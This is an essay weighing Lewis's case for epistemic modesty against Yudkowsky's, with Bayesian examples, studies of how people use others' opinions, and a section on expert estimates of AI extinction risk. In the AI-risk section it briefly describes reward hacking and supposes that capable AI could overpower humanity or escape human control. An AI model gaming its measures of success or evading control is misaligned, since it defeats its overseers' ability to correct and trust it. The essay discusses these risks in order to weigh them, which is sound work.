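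When someone rejects your claim, Bayes's rule allows you to lower your opinion of their judgement, but it also requires you to become less confident in the claim. The crackpot lowers his opinion of everyone who disagrees and never revises the claim. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure of a claim, and a stranger is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 90 per cent of the time, or a poor one, who is right half the time. If she rejects the claim, the probability that she is a good judge should fall from 50 to 26 per cent, but your confidence in the claim should also fall, from 90 to 79 per cent. If two more such strangers independently reject it, your confidence should fall to 41 per cent.

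Lewis would object that this calculation takes your initial 90 per cent for granted. If you are as likely as the stranger to be a poor judge, your average accuracy is 70 per cent. Without other evidence, you should start at 70 per cent, and a single dissenter should lower your confidence to 50. How much you may lower your estimate of people's reliability because they disagree with you depends on what you already know about your own.

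### Whether modesty refutes itself

Lewis concedes that most epistemologists, and most of his cleverer friends, reject views like his, so by his own rule it seems he should reject strong modesty too. He suggests that some opponents may mean only that people are entitled to keep their views, not that people who do so are more accurate. He also points out that many theories run into trouble when they are applied to themselves. If you give some weight to disagreement and learn that most people give it less, you should give it less too, then reconsider this same disagreement by your new standard, and so on. You can escape the loop by ignoring disagreement altogether, but then you would also have to ignore the evidence of your neighbours' bins. Lewis settles for exempting modesty from its own demands, which he admits is inelegant.

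The philosopher Adam Elga proposed a similar exemption in 2010. Christensen finds this exemption hard to reconcile with the reasons for being modest. If philosophers are bad at finding the truth about controversial questions, they are presumably bad at finding the truth about disagreement too. He would let modesty apply to itself. He imagines a student called Modini, who lowers her credences when she learns that able people disagree with her. Some older students tell her that this is irrational, and that a rational person relies on their own mind whatever the evidence of its weaknesses. She concludes that they are probably right, because they know more philosophy than she does, but she keeps her modest credences. She now holds beliefs in a way she considers irrational, which philosophers call epistemic akrasia.

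Many philosophers think this could never be reasonable. One defence is that Modini expects her modest credences to be more accurate. Christensen shows that this depends on how she measures accuracy. Suppose her credence in some view is 0.75, and by the older students' standard it should be 0.95. If she measures error by the squared distance from the truth (1 if the view is true, 0 if it is false), she expects an error of about 0.19 from her own credence and 0.23 from theirs. If she uses the plain distance, she expects 0.375 from hers and 0.275 from theirs, so theirs looks better. Someone who defers to others about philosophy might also defer to them about how to measure accuracy, and adopt the plain measure.

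Christensen therefore prefers a simpler defence. If you learn that a lack of oxygen is muddling your thinking, you have reason to doubt the sum you have just done. But when Modini learns that her credence breaks the older students' rule, she learns nothing that counts against the credence itself, so she has no reason to change it. If Christensen is right, a modest person needs no special exemption, but can't be very confident that modesty is correct. His view is also weaker than Lewis's. He asks only that people's confidence appropriately reflect the evidence of their own fallibility, which doesn't commit him to giving every peer equal weight.

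### Fear of failing and of overreaching

Yudkowsky leaves the psychology of modesty until last because he thinks it is bad form to explain why people hold a view before arguing that it is wrong. He suspects that two emotions make modesty attractive. One is anxious underconfidence, a fear of failure out of proportion to its consequences. He describes talking to someone who wanted to work at a start-up to gain the experience to found their own. They had programmed in every previous job but wouldn't call themselves a programmer, and thought they might need three months of study before facing an interview like Google's. He suggested trying one interview first.

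Three months of study is about 65 working days. If an interview takes one day and failing it does no lasting harm, it is worth trying first if the chance that it makes the study unnecessary is more than about 1 in 65. As with the light bulbs, Lewis would have no reason to disagree. Yudkowsky complains that anxious people don't run such tests even when they have little to lose. He once met someone who liked physics but was training to be a nurse because they were certain they could succeed at nursing.

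The other emotion drives what he calls status regulation, the impulse to put down people who claim more standing than others grant them. Because status is scarce, he expects people to defend it with put-downs that are hard to rebut. He sees a similar put-down in the reply that any crackpot could say the same. He notices that people who try to do much better than the norm are often told they are overconfident, while people who attempt less than their record justifies are seldom told they are underconfident. Someone who cared only about accuracy would object to both. Yudkowsky says he seems to lack this emotion, and compares himself to an asexual person looking at sexual desire.

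The asymmetry has other possible explanations. Someone who overreaches may ask other people for money or trust, and their failures are easy to see. Nobody notices the company a timid person never founded. Lewis also anticipates the accusation that critics of arrogance only want people to respect their betters. He says he objects to people who combine great confidence with a poor grasp of the subject.

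Yudkowsky warns that a suspect motive doesn't refute a view. Telling someone they can't beat the stock market can sound like a put-down, and some people may enjoy saying it for that reason, but it is still good advice. He says he felt distaste when he asked in print whether his friend John had trusted the Bank of Japan because of its status.

### How people use other people's opinions

Most experiments show people deferring too little rather than too much. Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021), in *Social information use and social information waste*, reviewed research on five kinds of task in which adults could combine their own information with other people's. They counted 45 studies in which participants made too little use of what others knew and four in which they made too much. In the simplest task, people estimate a quantity such as the height of Mount Everest, see another participant's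 estimate, and can then revise their own. If they have no reason to think either person knows more, they should move halfway toward the other estimate. In all 40 experiments of this type, participants moved less than halfway in at least one condition.

*Developmental differences in social information use under uncertainty* reports a similar experiment, in which 132 participants moved on average 37 per cent of the way towards a peer's estimate. At that rate, someone who guessed 8,000 metres and saw a guess of 9,000 would move to 8,370. Participants moved further when they were unsure of their own estimate or when the peer was confident, so they didn't simply ignore the other person.

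Morin and colleagues cite experiments in which participants gave too much weight even to someone else's estimate when the experimenters falsely presented it as the participant's own. This counts against the idea that people favour their own estimates because they know the reasons behind them. Western individualism doesn't explain the pattern well either, since the pattern also appears in Japan and China. *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information* (Cruz y Celis Peniche, 2026) tested whether people underuse social information because they see copying as riskier than exploring for themselves. In an online game, 240 British adults chose which of two crops to grow, and the results gave little support to that explanation.

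These findings support Lewis's suspicion that people trust themselves too much. They are less direct evidence about the emotions Yudkowsky describes, because someone can refuse to give up a guess about Mount Everest and still be terrified of a job interview. Morin and colleagues also say that their review is not a quantitative proof. Most participants were comparing themselves with strangers, and it is less clear how much they would have deferred to a central bank.

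Yudkowsky can reply that his claim concerns a particular community. He agrees that internet commenters are often overconfident, but estimates that 90 per cent of his recent advice to people he talks to in person has been to be less underconfident. In the book's conclusion, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, he says he expects the book to be more useful to underconfident readers. He also calls both modesty and immodesty bad heuristics, because people who correct for one error tend to overshoot. The 90 per cent figure is weak evidence even about this community, though, since people who seek advice may be less sure of themselves than those who don't.

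Lewis knows the same community and is highly confident that it is not modest enough. He complains about amateurs who announce solutions to famous problems without knowing the basics. He also thinks the community's members defer far too much to a few admired thinkers. He and Yudkowsky may each be partly right, since the same person can be too timid to apply for a job and too sure of a theory of free will that they picked up from a friend.

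## Theories, outside views and confidence about AI risk

Modesty can also mean distrusting theories in general, including your own. Some support for this comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent many years scoring experts' political forecasts. He borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory, and foxes, who rely on many smaller observations. The hedgehogs did substantially worse on average.

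In *Blind Empiricism*, Yudkowsky (2017) accepts this result, along with a 2002 study of Christmas shopping by Buehler, Griffin and Ross. On average, people who described in detail where, when and how they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before. Students who expected to hand in assignments ten days early finished one day before the deadline, as they said they usually did. Yudkowsky agrees that for tasks like these, you should base your estimate on how long they took last time.

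Yudkowsky thinks outside views fail when a case is new and its causes differ from those of earlier cases. The engineers who plotted the course of the first moon rocket couldn't look up how previous ones had fared, so they relied on physics. People who disagree about a new case tend to choose whichever reference class favours their side, which he calls "reference class tennis". A sceptic about AI risk can point to all the failed predictions of the end of the world, while someone who is worried can point to the many species that died out after humans reached their territory. Yudkowsky thinks you can only decide which comparison is relevant by asking how AI would cause a disaster, which requires an inside view.

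Lewis could answer that if you can't find the right reference class, you should be less confident, not more willing to trust your own model. Suppose two classes seem equally suitable, and 1 per cent of cases end in disaster in one and 50 per cent in the other. Your estimate should then be about 25 per cent. You would need a theory to justify a much higher or lower estimate, and that theory would need to be tested.

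### Predicting experiments in advance

Yudkowsky wants people to test theories by making predictions before they see the results. When others proposed writing code to test an AI idea he considered important, he asked to see the code before hearing the result so he could try to predict it. He thinks researchers need to practise this on harmless systems, because an AI much more capable than humans could kill the people experimenting on it if they hadn't foreseen what it would do. He also worried that someone would present a result he had expected as evidence against his theory. A supporter of his research institute with a strong technical background objected to his request. Yudkowsky suspects this person took "making a prediction" to mean ignoring the experiment.

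One theory that Yudkowsky thinks people misread is about reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its designers measure success. He expects systems to become more helpful as they become more capable, until they can find exploits that their designers can't foresee. Good behaviour from a weak system therefore doesn't refute him, but it doesn't support him either, since people who expect no trouble would predict the same thing. A theory is hard to test safely if its distinctive predictions only concern very capable systems.

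Yudkowsky also recounts conversations with two company founders, in versions he admits are unfair to them. One wanted to show users a primitive web product as soon as possible, and Yudkowsky predicted they wouldn't want it because it wasn't the best tool for any task they had. The other didn't expect his company to outgrow the average firm in a related industry, although its customers had different needs. Several readers sided with the founders. One, a software engineer, said early users find faults the designer would never notice. Another, Sarah Constantin, wouldn't bet a company on plausible reasoning about markets, though she agreed that even quick trials need some theory, since nobody can test everything. A third asked how the first founder's plan differed from Anna Salamon's advice to improvise a lesson and see what happened. Yudkowsky had concluded from that episode that he should always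 try the improvised version first, so he can't easily dismiss the comparison.

### What the experts think about AI risk

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Yudkowsky recalls that before 2015, researchers put plenty of effort into making AI more capable and almost none into alignment. He asks whether he should have inferred from this that there was no useful alignment work to do. The answer depends on whether academics would have taken up the problem if it were real.

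Suppose you start at 50 per cent that the alignment problem is real, and you think academics would ignore an unreal problem 95 per cent of the time. If they would also ignore a real one 80 per cent of the time, because working on it did nothing for their careers, their silence should only lower your probability to 46 per cent. If they would ignore a real one just 20 per cent of the time, it should fall to 17 per cent. The incentives at the time make the 80 per cent figure more plausible, and interest in alignment grew considerably afterwards, so the silence looks more like a gap in expertise than a considered judgement.

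In 2017 Lewis counted AI as the rationalist community's one big win, but he would still have moved his own view towards that of AI researchers who doubted the danger. These positions are consistent, because someone can notice a neglected problem early and still overestimate how likely it is to end in disaster.

In a survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2017, the median respondent put a 5 per cent chance on human-level AI having an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered a question about AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median was again 5 per cent, but a minority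 gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. AI Impacts, which runs these surveys, adds in its *FAQ* that three other versions of the question got similar answers, with a median of 10 per cent for one of them.

The typical researcher's estimate hardly moved between the two surveys, despite rapid progress in AI. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that speculation about extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. That is an argument about priorities, so the 5 per cent figure could be right even if the critics are correct.

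Other groups give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to a similar question, asked of the audience before an event at Harvard, but people who attend such events are probably more worried than most. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01 per cent for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun to 99.9 per cent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yudkowsky's estimate is over 95 per cent, and that of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, is 10 to 20 per cent. Some of these people mean extinction and others mean a permanent loss of human control, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

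In 2026 several prominent researchers gave public warnings. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported one in September, after a colleague at the AI company Anthropic resigned over similar concerns. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, warning in September of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

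In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. We can't infer from this how likely they think extinction is, since a 5 per cent chance is enough for many people to want a slowdown.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by contrast, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, because people and organisations take a long time to change how they work. They doubt that AI will suddenly become a superintelligence beyond human control.

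A modest person has to decide who counts as an expert on AI risk. Researchers who build AI systems know how they work, but may have thought little about how society would respond to them. Alignment researchers have thought about the danger for longer, but many of them chose the field because they were already worried. Lewis discounts the religious belief of philosophers of religion for the same kind of reason. Superforecasters, the people with the best scores in Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, have good general judgement but usually no special knowledge of AI.

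### What deference would imply

Suppose one person gives a credence of 0.95 to an AI catastrophe and twenty peers each give 0.10. The average of all twenty-one is 0.14, and under strong modesty the worried person should adopt it. If ten of the peers then move to 0.50, the average rises to 0.33. The worried person's credence should then more than double, even if that person has learned nothing new about AI. By the same reasoning, the warnings of 2026 should have raised the credence of anyone who considers the people giving them to be experts.

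The weight you give one person can matter almost as much. If the worried person counts as five peers because they have studied the subject longest, the first average rises from 0.14 to 0.27. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) argued that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's views more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time thinking about AI risk.

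### Yudkowsky's track record

Garfinkel's main evidence was a series of dramatic predictions by Yudkowsky. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably lead to human extinction. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement making a breakthrough with little computing power, after which their AI would rapidly improve itself. Recent AI systems, which rely on huge amounts of computing power and data, are a poor match for that scenario.

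Garfinkel called these examples cherry-picked and said that a full review would be more favourable to Yudkowsky. After a long discussion with readers, he conceded that he hadn't really shown how much weight Yudkowsky's views deserved, but he still thought Yudkowsky was biased towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He added that the first person to take an idea seriously may have done so because they were too confident in it.

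Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that Yudkowsky had been one of the best thinkers on a very difficult topic, and that people who make no big claims avoid a mixed record only because they have no predictions to judge. Ngo also thought Yudkowsky overconfident. He proposed correcting for this but still giving a good deal of weight to Yudkowsky's way of seeing the problem, because choosing which ideas to take seriously matters more than exact probabilities. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, answered that the probabilities matter a great deal to people deciding where to spend money. For example, preventing a deadly pandemic protects humanity's long-run future only if AI doesn't end that future anyway. If the chance of AI catastrophe is 95 per cent, this work has that benefit in 5 per cent of cases. If the chance is 14 per cent, it has the benefit in 86 per cent of cases, so it is worth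 about 17 times as much.

Ngo also noticed that scoring people on their public statements favours those who announce all-things-considered credences over those who publish their impressions, as Lewis recommends. This is a fair point about bold conjectures, but it is a weaker defence of Yudkowsky's plans for building AI, because he spent years working on them.

In a comment on a post by the economist Bryan Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky said that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one that the program AlphaGo wouldn't beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and one that Donald Trump wouldn't become president. He said he had taken the same side as the superforecasters both times, although later commenters questioned whether they had shared his view of AlphaGo. If he remembered correctly, these losses are weak evidence against immodesty, because a modest person would have made the same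 mistakes.

Yudkowsky lost another bet to his friend John, who expected AI to improve faster on certain measures than Yudkowsky did. As with the AlphaGo bet, he lost because he underestimated AI. The case that most damages his argument is his early support for Gary Taubes, a journalist who blames obesity on carbohydrates more than on overeating. Yudkowsky himself lists it among the contrarian claims he got badly wrong. Carl Shulman credited him with some striking successes, but thought he overestimated how dysfunctional academic fields are and should look harder for good reasons behind their views.

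Yudkowsky did better with a forecast about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In late 2021 he and Christiano discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* puts Christiano's probability at 8 per cent and Yudkowsky's at 16 per cent or more. In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, enough for gold, and Christiano confirmed that the answer was yes.

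By Bayes's rule, someone who had trusted the two men equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, they would trust Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky. One reader thought even the factor of two was far too large, because neither man had put much effort into the question. Both men had also thought a gold medal unlikely. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) pointed out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, though AI has since gone well beyond school contests.

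Superforecasters did worse on the same event. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and subject experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave the olympiad result a probability of 2.3 per cent and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Across this and three other measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave them 24.6 per cent. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, so they weren't cautious about everything.

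This is a problem for anyone who would defer to superforecasters about AI, but it doesn't justify trusting individuals instead. On the 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. That is what Lewis would expect. The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so you can't use the scores to tell whether people who fear extinction are more reliable than people who dismiss it.

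### From AI progress to extinction

Someone who foresaw how quickly AI would improve was right about one part of the argument for extinction. The argument also requires that very capable systems have goals that conflict with human survival, that people fail to correct this in time, and that the systems can overpower humanity. Before the olympiad result, Christiano said that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, and of a sudden jump in AI's abilities from 30 to 50 per cent. These would be large changes, and a sudden jump would leave less time to correct mistakes. But he also said the bet had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence, and it is even weaker evidence about what an AI would want.

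Nobody can build up a record of correct predictions of human extinction, and betting on it is awkward because the winner can't collect. In 2017 Caplan got around this by paying Yudkowsky $100 upfront. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. Scott Sumner asked in the comments how this differed from any other loan, since nobody repays a mortgage after the world ends either. Caplan saw it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 per cent, the rate at which $100 doubles in thirteen years. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed elsewhere at 2 per cent, he would have owed only about $129 in 2030, and the ordinary loan would have been the better deal however likely he thought the end of the world was. Yudkowsky also said he had offered the bet partly to exploit Caplan's habit of winning, and that it didn't necessarily express a strong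 opinion. For both reasons, the bet is poor evidence even of what Yudkowsky believed.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence using anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. They are nearly certain of this conditional claim, which still allows that humanity may survive by not building superintelligence. They think the outcome of building it is easy to predict, although it is hard to predict when it will arrive.

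The arguments of 2017 can't support that much confidence by themselves. To move from 0.10 to 0.95, you need evidence that is 171 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Even if you accept the case against modesty, ignore the experts' 0.10 and start from even odds, you still need evidence that is 19 times as likely if the claim is true, and it has to come from facts about AI. The inadequacy thesis can help explain why companies might race to build something that endangers everyone, including themselves, but it doesn't show that alignment is too difficult for them.

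Near-certainty is also hard to reach when a conclusion depends on several uncertain steps. If the argument needs four independent steps and you are 95 per cent sure of each, you should be only 81 per cent sure of the conclusion. To be 95 per cent sure of it, you would need to be almost 99 per cent sure of each step. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the steps aren't independent, and that there are many ways for a superintelligence to go wrong and few for it to go right. If they are right, high confidence is reasonable, but that depends on how training shapes an AI's goals and how well researchers can detect and fix bad ones. The 2017 book doesn't try to settle these questions.
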